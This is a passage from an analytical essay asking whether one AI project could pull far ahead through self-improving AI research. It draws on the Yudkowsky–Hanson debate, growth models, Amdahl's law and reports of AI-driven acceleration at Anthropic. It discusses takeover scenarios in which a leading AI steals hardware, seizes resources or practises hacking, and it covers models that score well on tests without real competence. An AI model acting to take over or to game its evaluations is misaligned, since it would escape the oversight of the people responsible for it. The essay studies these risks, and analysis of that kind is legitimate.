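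Davidson estimated that the doubling time just after AI reaches human level would be about a year, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that the company would have much more powerful AI by then, so faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought. He still considered the whole scenario unlikely. So if we count only the AI industry, one huge race becomes two, a fairly short one in software and a long one in robots and factories.

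### Bostrom's ratio and Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In Bostrom's equation, progress equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. A project might therefore progress many times faster than others either by applying more design effort or by having a system that is easier to improve.

Recalcitrance depends mostly on the problem, though, and rivals face the same one. Three of Bostrom's reasons for expecting it to be low (refined brain emulations, more reading and more hardware) would help rivals too, so they would speed up the whole field without giving any one project much of a lead. A clever software insight that only one team had would give that team an advantage. Bostrom thought such an insight was possible, but the philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom gives no evidence that it is likely.

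Optimization power is more promising, because after the crossover a project's system supplies most of the effort to improve itself, and rivals don't have that system. But they will have their own systems, so the advantage depends on how much worse those are.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) put the question in terms of *returns on cognitive reinvestment*. A mind can use its thinking to get a larger brain, a faster one or a better design, and then use the improved thinking to do the same again. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k further neutrons, and the reaction dies out if k is below 1. In Fermi's pile, k reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

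The reaction was that slow only because a few of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had alone given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky described three possible ranges of k for AI. If k is below 1, each improvement leads to a smaller one and progress dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy and no single system matters much. He attributed this view to Hanson but warned that Hanson had not confirmed holding it. If k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the first system to reach that point rewrites its software, buys or steals more hardware, and gets far ahead of everyone else before anyone needs to build a chip factory.

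Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving brains did not seem to become drastically harder. He also noted that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to redesign their own neurons. An AI could use its gains to redesign itself, so he expected its growth to be much faster than anything in economic history.

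That argument is about k, and two neighboring piles can both have a high k. The first system has a special advantage only if crossing 1 makes a sudden difference. Suppose each improvement leads to a further one k times as large. The total gain is then the initial gain times 1/(1 − k), which is 20 times if k is 0.95 and 50 times if k is 0.98. At 1.02 the total grows without limit, so two projects with nearly equal methods could get very different results. But the project at 0.98 already gets a lot of help from its own system and needs only a small further advance to cross the threshold. The first project's lead depends on how fast it grows before that happens.

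### How many von Neumanns?

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* summarises the three kinds of superhuman mind that Bostrom distinguishes in *Superintelligence*. A *speed* superintelligence thinks faster than people do. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together outperform any existing system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Each could raise a project's productivity. Hanson objected in 2014 that Bostrom was listing advantages of digital minds over human ones, and that all software has them. These advantages explain why machines might outperform people, but not why one project's machines would outperform everyone else's.

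The same reader who wanted to compare a project with the AI industry suggested locating the disagreement by asking how many copies of John von Neumann would match the intellectual output of everyone else in AI development. Von Neumann was a mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb and early computers, and his colleagues regarded him as exceptionally quick even among great scientists. The reader guessed fewer than ten copies, and possibly only one. The reader thought that one von Neumann with the money and staff of the Manhattan Project might not quite match its other geniuses, but that ten of him would almost certainly beat fifty of them.

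In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, the easy discoveries are gone, and millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one would. By contrast, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* describes an AI more intelligent than a team of 100 von Neumanns who think 100 times as fast as people.

If contributions simply add up, ten copies of von Neumann could match a field of 10,000 ordinary researchers only if each copy contributed as much as a thousand of them. A thousand seems too high for a field where progress depends on running experiments, since a brilliant researcher waits as long as anyone else for a model to finish training.

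However, the number matters much less once somebody can run a mind like von Neumann's on a computer. Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated that the computers used for training could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated that if AI reached expert level at research and cost about as much to run as it does now, a single leading developer could have the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ.

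The reader asked whether Hanson might accept that three von Neumanns could beat the industry but deny that one team would get them while its rivals still had only Edward Tellers and Richard Feynmans, two other famous physicists of the Manhattan Project. Suppose the leader has a fifth of the industry's computers and runs von Neumanns on them, while everyone else runs Feynmans. The leader matches the rest of the industry combined if one von Neumann does the work of four Feynmans. The leader therefore needs its best model to be considerably better than everyone else's at the same moment, but it doesn't need a mind worth a thousand experts.

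Greater quality may also help less in some fields than in others. Sotala notes that errors in weather forecasts grow with time, and that many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements to extend further ahead. He accepts that these limits exist but sees no reason to think people are already close to them. This suggests that greater quality would multiply innovation by a large factor in mathematics or programming, and by a smaller one where new data arrive slowly.

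*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that a superintelligence wouldn't need the human economy because it could build a highly productive one of its own from scratch. Hanson replied in the comments that an AI becomes so much better than all the others only after it has exploded in power, so its superintelligence can't explain the early stages. He was discussing why the AI's owners would fail to notice what was happening, but the point also applies to the productivity multiple. A project has to start with the multiple it can get from a system about as good as its rivals'.

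### When software improves itself

Since 2023, researchers have built models of AI self-improvement with quantities that can be measured. A *software intelligence explosion* is a period when AI progress accelerates entirely because of better software, while the stock of computers stays fixed. Eth and Davidson asked whether one would follow once AI could do all AI research.

Their answer turns on the returns to research, r. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software doubles r times. Here a doubling of software can mean that the same computers run twice as many equally good AI researchers. The argument then goes as follows:

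1. Let E be the total research effort so far. The level of software is S = Eʳ.
2. Once AI does all the research, the effort made each month is proportional to S, because better software means more or better researchers.
3. The growth rate of software is therefore proportional to S^(1 − 1/r).

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is exactly 1, growth stays steady, and if r is less than 1, it slows down. The table shows how much difference the value of r makes.

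| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Improvement in software before progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | Never happens |
| 1.0 | Equally long | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | About 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | About 130-fold |

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which implies that r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three branches of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if r stayed at such levels and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is now within about a year and a half of full automation.

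These estimates are shaky. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the wide disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and criticises both the data and the models used so far. One difficulty is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers. If some of the past progress came from running more experiments, the added researchers account for less of it, and r is lower than estimated.

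Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered two quantities besides r: the initial speed-up from automating research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They thought there was about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress happening in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten, though they had little confidence in the specific numbers. The limits matter most if r is only just above 1, because software may reach them long before it has improved a millionfold.

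Limited computing power could also slow the process. AI research needs both thinking and experiments, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more of one can make up for less of the other. If not, extra researchers would soon be left waiting for computers to run their experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but could still happen if small experiments remain informative. They consider the evidence mixed.

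A newer model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), separates two ways AI progress can help research. Better software can run more AI on the same computers, and it can let AI do tasks that only people could do before. The paper calculates a return for each and finds that an explosion happens only if the smaller return is greater than 1. A laboratory might double its number of AI researchers every few months and still not accelerate for long if people had to make certain decisions and that share of the work shrank too slowly. This resembles the earlier point about averages and weak points, and it expresses Hanson's emphasis on many separate abilities mathematically.

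Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation had not reached the threshold for an explosion by September 2026, but were probably approaching it.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude smarter than people. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human level.

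First, an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. A short period of fast growth is not enough, because such periods usually end. In 1960, researchers fitted an accelerating curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad uses this increase to challenge Bostrom's worked example, which assumes that roughly constant effort had doubled computer capacity every 18 months.

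The models already include diminishing returns, so this objection is weaker than it looks. Diminishing returns don't by themselves prevent an explosion, because ideas can get harder to find while r is still above 1. Computer chips are a good example. If capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research rose 18-fold, which is about four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. If chips had been able to do all the research themselves, r would have been about 5. They couldn't, and some of the gain came from better tools and bigger factories.

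Thorstad's third objection is that bottlenecks limit the productivity multiple. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. A project that needs a multiple of 999 can leave only about 0.1 per cent of its work at the old speed, while one that needs a multiple of 4 can leave a quarter. Bottlenecks are therefore close to fatal for the tiny project in Hanson's scenario, and much less serious for a large AI company competing with a few others.

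Chan and colleagues reply that sufficiently fast automation of both hardware and software research could still cause an explosion in principle, but they admit that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate. The fourth objection is that hardware progress faces physical constraints. Factories, minerals and energy take time to obtain, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. A software explosion would avoid these constraints at first because it uses existing computers, but it would eventually reach the limits of what they can do.

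The last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

Eth and Davidson's model can partly avoid this, since running twice as many copies of an AI researcher doubles the workforce even if no copy becomes more intelligent. But a larger workforce duplicates more effort, and some problems may need better researchers rather than more of them. Thorstad's choice of scale also matters. Each equal gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so the same progress looks linear when measured in ratings and exponential when measured in odds.

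The objections are strongest against confident predictions that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude. They are weaker against predictions of an acceleration that lasts a year or two, which could be enough for one project to get well ahead.

### From acceleration to a lead

The condition r > 1 doesn't determine who benefits. If every laboratory automates its research in the same month, all of them speed up and their shares stay the same. Hanson accepts that AI might make the world economy double every month. A project with a thousandth of that economy would still need about ten more doublings than everyone else to catch up. To do that in a year, it would have to double about every 17 days, or 22 times while the world doubled 12 times. That is less than twice the world's growth rate. Faster global growth makes the required speed look less extraordinary by comparison, but the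 project still has to make up the same ten doublings.

Accelerating growth can work against a small project. Forethought modelled countries whose growth speeds up as their economies get bigger. If each country keeps to itself, the largest grows fastest and eventually produces nearly everything. If the others trade with one another, they behave like one large economy, and a single country can outgrow them only if it starts with more than half of the world's output. The same mechanism gives everyone else the advantage over a project that has 0.1 per cent of output, provided they share their gains.

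What a small project can have is a head start. If all projects follow the same path and the leader is some months ahead, it is better by however much software improves in those months:

productivity multiple = 2^(lead / doubling time)

A three-month lead gives a project an advantage of only 1.4 times if software doubles every six months, but 8 times if it doubles every month and about 8,000 times if it doubles every week. A worldwide acceleration could therefore turn into a local explosion, because a project with a small head start would get far ahead when software is improving quickly, even without a secret theory of intelligence. This is the best answer to Hanson's question about what could give one project such a huge advantage.

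A project has the lead it needs when this multiple equals the one required. With a fifth of the industry's computers, it must be two doublings ahead, which means a lead of one year at the present pace, or two months if software doubles every month. With a thousandth of the computers, it must be ten doublings ahead, which means five years at the present pace or ten months at the faster one. These figures assume that rivals learn nothing from the leader in the meantime.

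## Whether skill at AI research would be enough

A head start in AI software helps a project overtake the world only if the software can also give it the other abilities it needs. Hanson thinks those abilities require better versions of thousands of modules. Believers in a local explosion can reply that a project need only excel at AI research, and that its AI will then develop the other abilities.

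### Research first, everything else later

Simple arithmetic shows why the reply is attractive. Suppose a broadly able system needs 1,000 modules and a project's staff take a day to make each one superhuman, so that doing them all takes 1,000 days. If AI research needs only 100 of the modules, the staff can finish those in 100 days and hand over to a system that works ten times as fast. It does the other 900 in 90 days, for a total of 190. But if AI research needs 800 of the modules, the total is 820 days, and doing those first saves the project little time.

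The calculation also assumes that a system good at AI research can improve the modules for medicine or diplomacy as easily as those for AI research.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues against the idea that skill at AI research would be enough, which he calls almost the default story of AI progress. He points out that AI companies once talked about general intelligence and now concentrate on coding and AI research. AI 2027, a scenario for the next few years, forecasts that full automation of coding will lead within a year to systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

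Hanson doubted that a project could usefully specialise in innovation itself, because he thought there were hundreds of specific kinds of learning. But AI research is narrower than innovation in general, and companies already specialise in it. His objection applies to AI research only if that research needs a large share of the skills that everything else needs.

### The work inside an AI laboratory

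AI researchers think of ideas, write code, run experiments, judge the results and choose what to work on next. In 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported how well the company's models do several of these jobs. All the figures in the table are Anthropic's own, and in the second and fourth rows a copy of Claude was the judge.

| Work | What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
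| Writing code | Share of the company's new code that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Solving open-ended coding problems | Share of sessions that succeeded without correction | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Experimenting towards a fixed goal | Speed-up of a program that trains a small model | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Choosing the next step | Share of selected cases in which the model's choice beat the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

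For the third row, Anthropic gives each new model some training code and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The result in that row is superhuman on a real piece of research work, but people set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

The fourth row looks more like a test of judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a bad choice, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, decided whose choice was better. Because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, a score of 64 per cent doesn't mean the model usually has better judgement than a researcher. The rise from 51 per cent is more informative, because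 the cases stayed the same while the models changed.

Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a whole project in AI safety. They had to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as it does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with each other, and reached 97 per cent.

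The agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, but used only about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. Agents that can try hundreds of ideas against a fixed score may find methods that work mainly in the setting where they were tested.

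*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also collects evidence from outside Anthropic, which is more mixed. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found in 2025 that AI-generated ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with people's ideas. In 2026, Trehan and Chopra examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. Developers report that their recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

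So models are as uneven within AI research as they are elsewhere, which supports Hanson's view that the job takes many separate skills. But successive versions of Claude improved at every kind of work in the table, and Anthropic did not build a separate system for each. This is some evidence that the gains came from a few general improvements, though it is weaker because Anthropic trains its models so heavily for coding.

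### How the slowest work limits the rest

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI can do 80 hours of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and runs about 3.6 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share a of the work k times, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. With a at 0.8, the speed-up can never exceed 5, even if AI does its share instantly.

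| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If a project already does 80 per cent of the work ten times faster, it gains more by extending that speed-up to 95 per cent of the work than by making the original 80 per cent ten times faster again. Hanson would expect research to work this way, with a project gaining more from becoming good at extra tasks than from getting even better at the ones it has mastered.

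Anthropic has run into this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company found that human review became the slowest step as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic then had Claude review code as well. A test on past changes to its software found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. Progress will look like Hanson's long list of modules if each new bottleneck takes another specialised effort to remove, but not if the next general model removes most of them.

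Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent measures how much of the code Claude wrote, not how many hours researchers used to spend writing code, so it is not the a in the formula. Researchers spend much of their time on other things.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so Anthropic did not gain four years of progress. When AI makes a task faster, people do more of it, including work that was not worth doing before. Gains in individual productivity therefore overstate the progress of the whole company.

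Anthropic accepts that its models are still much worse than people at choosing goals, and considers the objection that this is the most important part of research. It replies that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart. In between, developers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude can already do well. If people only chose the direction, and this was 5 per cent of the work, research could still go up to 20 times as fast.

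This means Hanson's belief in many small contributions weakens his own argument. A system that can make many of them with little effort can speed up the field without any great insight. His long list of details is much less of an obstacle if machines can work through it.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a more systematic measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task with no person involved. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two levels that matter most at present. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

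According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks drawn from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted the tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories in the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

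By August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

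The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. Suppose its percentages were shares of working time. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads became instant and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. If the 64 per cent on which Claude collaborates also went twice as fast, research would go 2.4 times as fast. The overall speedup depends heavily on how much time collaboration saves.

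The breadth of the change is more relevant to Hanson's argument. Hundreds of task categories moved up the scale within months, faster than a company could plausibly have built a separate module for each. But AI research is a small part of the economy, and it consists largely of computer work by people who know how to test and train AI.

### METR's investigation

Outsiders could not check such figures until November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared. METR is a California nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Over about 11 weeks, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined its internal data.

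METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main measurement, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, was 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

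METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80 per cent of the acceleration came from using AI, though METR considered this figure very uncertain. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. People still directed the research and used AI mostly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

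Anthropic's employees thought AI had helped them far more than this. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company equally. Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with METR's result. If AI made staff 12 times as fast and the whole company 1.9 times as fast, then by the formula only about half of the original work had sped up. The other half might include waiting for experiments to finish.

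Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it. The review also noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind. By November, METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August risk report also understated the acceleration.

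The size of the estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's own recent estimates were at least 1.5 and then 1.7, before METR added data from the newest internal models. The post adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

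Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He agreed with many of the conclusions, and said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to tell exactly how much.

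METR itself warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index consists of tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The finding is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research without being able to do all of it, but much weaker evidence that abilities outside the laboratory are improving twice as fast.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

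A twofold speed-up might be a single gain or the start of a continuing process. Cunningham and colleagues, whose work METR supported, call an acceleration *self-sustaining* if AI can keep speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside resources such as human staff and training compute. They derived a condition for this from three *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. The acceleration sustains itself if

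(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is essentially the r in Eth and Davidson's model, in which AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues keep people involved in the research and ask how much more of it the laboratory gets done with each improvement in its AI models.

They estimated the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort to improve them had both tripled each year. At a return of 1, doubling efficiency has to at least double research effort. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points, so each point has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model would have to make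 Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

The actual increase seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Staff at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, because the staff were estimating their own productivity. Technical workers in general reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times in a METR survey.

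They conclude that the acceleration was not self-sustaining over this period, but the inputs are so uncertain that the answer could change. They cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. That would raise the return to research to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, which a rate of 9 per cent would exceed. But if Claude had only doubled productivity, the rate would be 4.4 per cent, below both thresholds.

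The average may also hide a recent rise. Employees who reported a twelvefold gain in October had reported about half as much a few months earlier, when their best model was Claude Mythos 5. If productivity doubled with the newest internal model, it passed the 15 per cent threshold unless that model scored more than about 5 points above Mythos 5. Polls of this kind are weak evidence, but they show how quickly the estimate could become out of date. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

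Even an acceleration that meets the condition may soon stop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a *growth spurt*, in which AI improves only some of the algorithms that a system needs. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by at most half, as in Amdahl's law. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

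Computing power may set another limit, because some algorithms help only at a large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the Transformer. An extreme version of this is

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is the efficiency of algorithms and T is the compute available for training. Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T, and after that the laboratory needs more computers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less gloomy explanation. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large computers because they expected to have larger computers. If they had to work with a fixed supply, they might look for different improvements.

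All these limits concern AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues also separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which produce most of the value in the economy. Because the feedback can run entirely through narrow capabilities, a laboratory could have self-sustaining progress in algorithms, coding and mathematics while its models improved at other work no faster than before. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near future, though they accept that a narrow system might become broad by discovering, for example, a far more efficient way of learning.

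### From AI research to other abilities

Reed gives reasons to expect the acceleration to stay narrow. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed imagines thousands of automated researchers in an isolated data centre, improving each new model against a set of tests. The models' scores would approach superintelligence without the models themselves doing so, because the researchers would have no way to tell whether the models were getting better at the real jobs that the tests represent.

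Reed's argument starts from the claim that AI models become good at what they can practise. Much recent progress has come from artificial environments in which a model attempts a task and is rewarded for success. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes these environments and describes an engineer spending a week on each one to correct one failure in a leading model. This is close to Hanson's picture of improving modules one at a time. Reed doubts that such work would be necessary if training on a few subjects improved everything else.

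Most jobs also leave few records that a model could practise on. A programmer's work consists of text, and the internet holds vast amounts of it. The internet also has plenty of text about negotiating or running a company, but it mostly describes the work and gives advice rather than recording the steps. Reed compares learning from it to training a chess program on commentary without any games. He thinks this is why a model can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but still play it badly.

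Believers in research-first progress can answer that automated researchers would find ways to learn from far fewer examples. Reed replies that for many tasks the right kind of data does not exist, so learning more efficiently would not help. He admits that his claim about what AI companies lack is partly a guess.

He also doesn't think simulations can fill the gap. Automated researchers who don't understand a job can't tell whether their simulation of it is accurate. Even in programming, where checking is relatively easy, the people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one popular test. And some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, no simulation of a market can reveal what customers will pay for a product that nobody has offered them yet.

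Reed makes a strong case that higher test scores don't automatically bring competence at everything. METR raises a similar concern when it warns that its index covers easily verified tasks. Reed's claim that skills don't carry over is weaker, because reinforcement learning on mathematics improved other skills in Huan and colleagues' experiment, though perhaps by less than the scores suggest.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI may not need to practise a job before it leaves the data centre. It might only need to be extremely good at learning on the job, as a clever person is in a new workplace. Reed considers this and asks how researchers could develop such a learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they could hold back whole subjects from the data they already have and see how fast a new model learns them. Games, mathematics, programming languages and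 historical records would provide a lot of variety. Such tests would favour subjects with good records, so they could not prove that the method would work for diplomacy. They could still show that one learning method was generally better than another.

A project might also be able to seize resources with a few skills that an AI can practise in a data centre. For example, an AI can practise hacking there because it can see at once whether an attack has worked.

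If Reed is right, the modules a project can't build in private are those that depend on information from the rest of the world. He expects AI companies to get this information by deploying their models in one industry after another and persuading customers to share their data. So his argument counts most against a secret project like the one in Hanson's scenario, and less against a company with customers throughout the economy. Such a company could acquire the missing abilities, but only as fast as its customers' work produced results to learn from.

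## Whether a lead stays inside one project

The lead times worked out earlier assume that rivals learn nothing from the leading project. *Spillover* is the part of a project's improvements that others adopt by buying, reading about, imitating or stealing them. If everything spilled over at once, even a huge acceleration inside one company would improve everyone's AI at the same time. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much would spill over.

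### The 2008 dispute

Yudkowsky based his argument on the AI of the time. A chess programmer could get a database of past games, but nobody sold the learned part of one AI system for use in another. The designs he saw at conferences on general AI were so different that he could hardly imagine two of them exchanging even plain facts.

He thought that even AIs with identical designs would have trouble sharing what they learned. In a post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he imagined two AIs with the same source code that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so they in effect think in different languages. They could match the two concepts by looking at the same apple at the same moment, and could slowly build a common language this way. But an AI would usually find it easier to get the raw data and learn from it again, especially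 as computing got cheaper.

He expected design improvements to stay within the project that made them for the same reason. An AI can change its own code more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. General algorithms would be easier to transfer, though he noted that few had ever been widely used. AIs would have to understand AI theory to adapt each other's improvements, and he doubted that many would reach that level before one of them took off.

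Hanson answered that almost every new technology begins in a confusing variety of styles and then settles on one that later seems obvious. Some early cars, for example, ran on steam. He argued that visionaries choose incompatible designs, but companies that sell software try much harder to match standards. He also thought that loners who start from nothing rarely beat groups whose members share their improvements. In his view, the transitions to farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than earlier transitions, mainly because information leaked more easily.

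Yudkowsky made two further points that don't depend on how AIs store their thoughts. First, competitors are less likely to share if their values differ, or if they are racing to be first to a great prize and not just for somewhat higher profits. Second, sharing among AIs might not help people. Human brains can't install an improved algorithm, so he compared people in an economy of AIs that trade improvements to a country in which nobody can invest. Sharing could therefore prevent one project from taking over but still leave humanity far behind.

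### What AI systems exchange now

Hanson was right that projects would share designs. Nearly all language models use the Transformer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that he was right on both questions about sharing, and notes that a better Transformer would help with speech and images as well as text. Developers routinely take a network trained for one purpose and use it as part of another system. They can also merge two image generators with different fine-tuning by averaging their parameters, which would be impossible if the two networks represented information in unrelated ways.

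Some readers of the essay sided with Yudkowsky on this point. One argued that averaging works only for image generators, and that one language model can improve another only by producing text for it to train on, not by exchanging anything internal. Another said that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything, which would have surprised a believer in Hanson's view.

The first reader's objection is partly wrong. FlexOlmo, the language model assembled from separately trained experts, works because every contributor trained alongside the same public model. Networks derived from the same model can therefore exchange parts. Yudkowsky's story about the apple fits well for networks that different companies trained from scratch, which still can't exchange parts.

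But improvements have other ways to spread. Yudkowsky was picturing AIs that trade directly with one another, but in practice human engineers read about a new method and use it in their next model. Language models also already share a language, since they all learned from human text. A developer that publishes a model's *weights*, the trained values of its parameters, lets a rival copy the whole system without translating anything.

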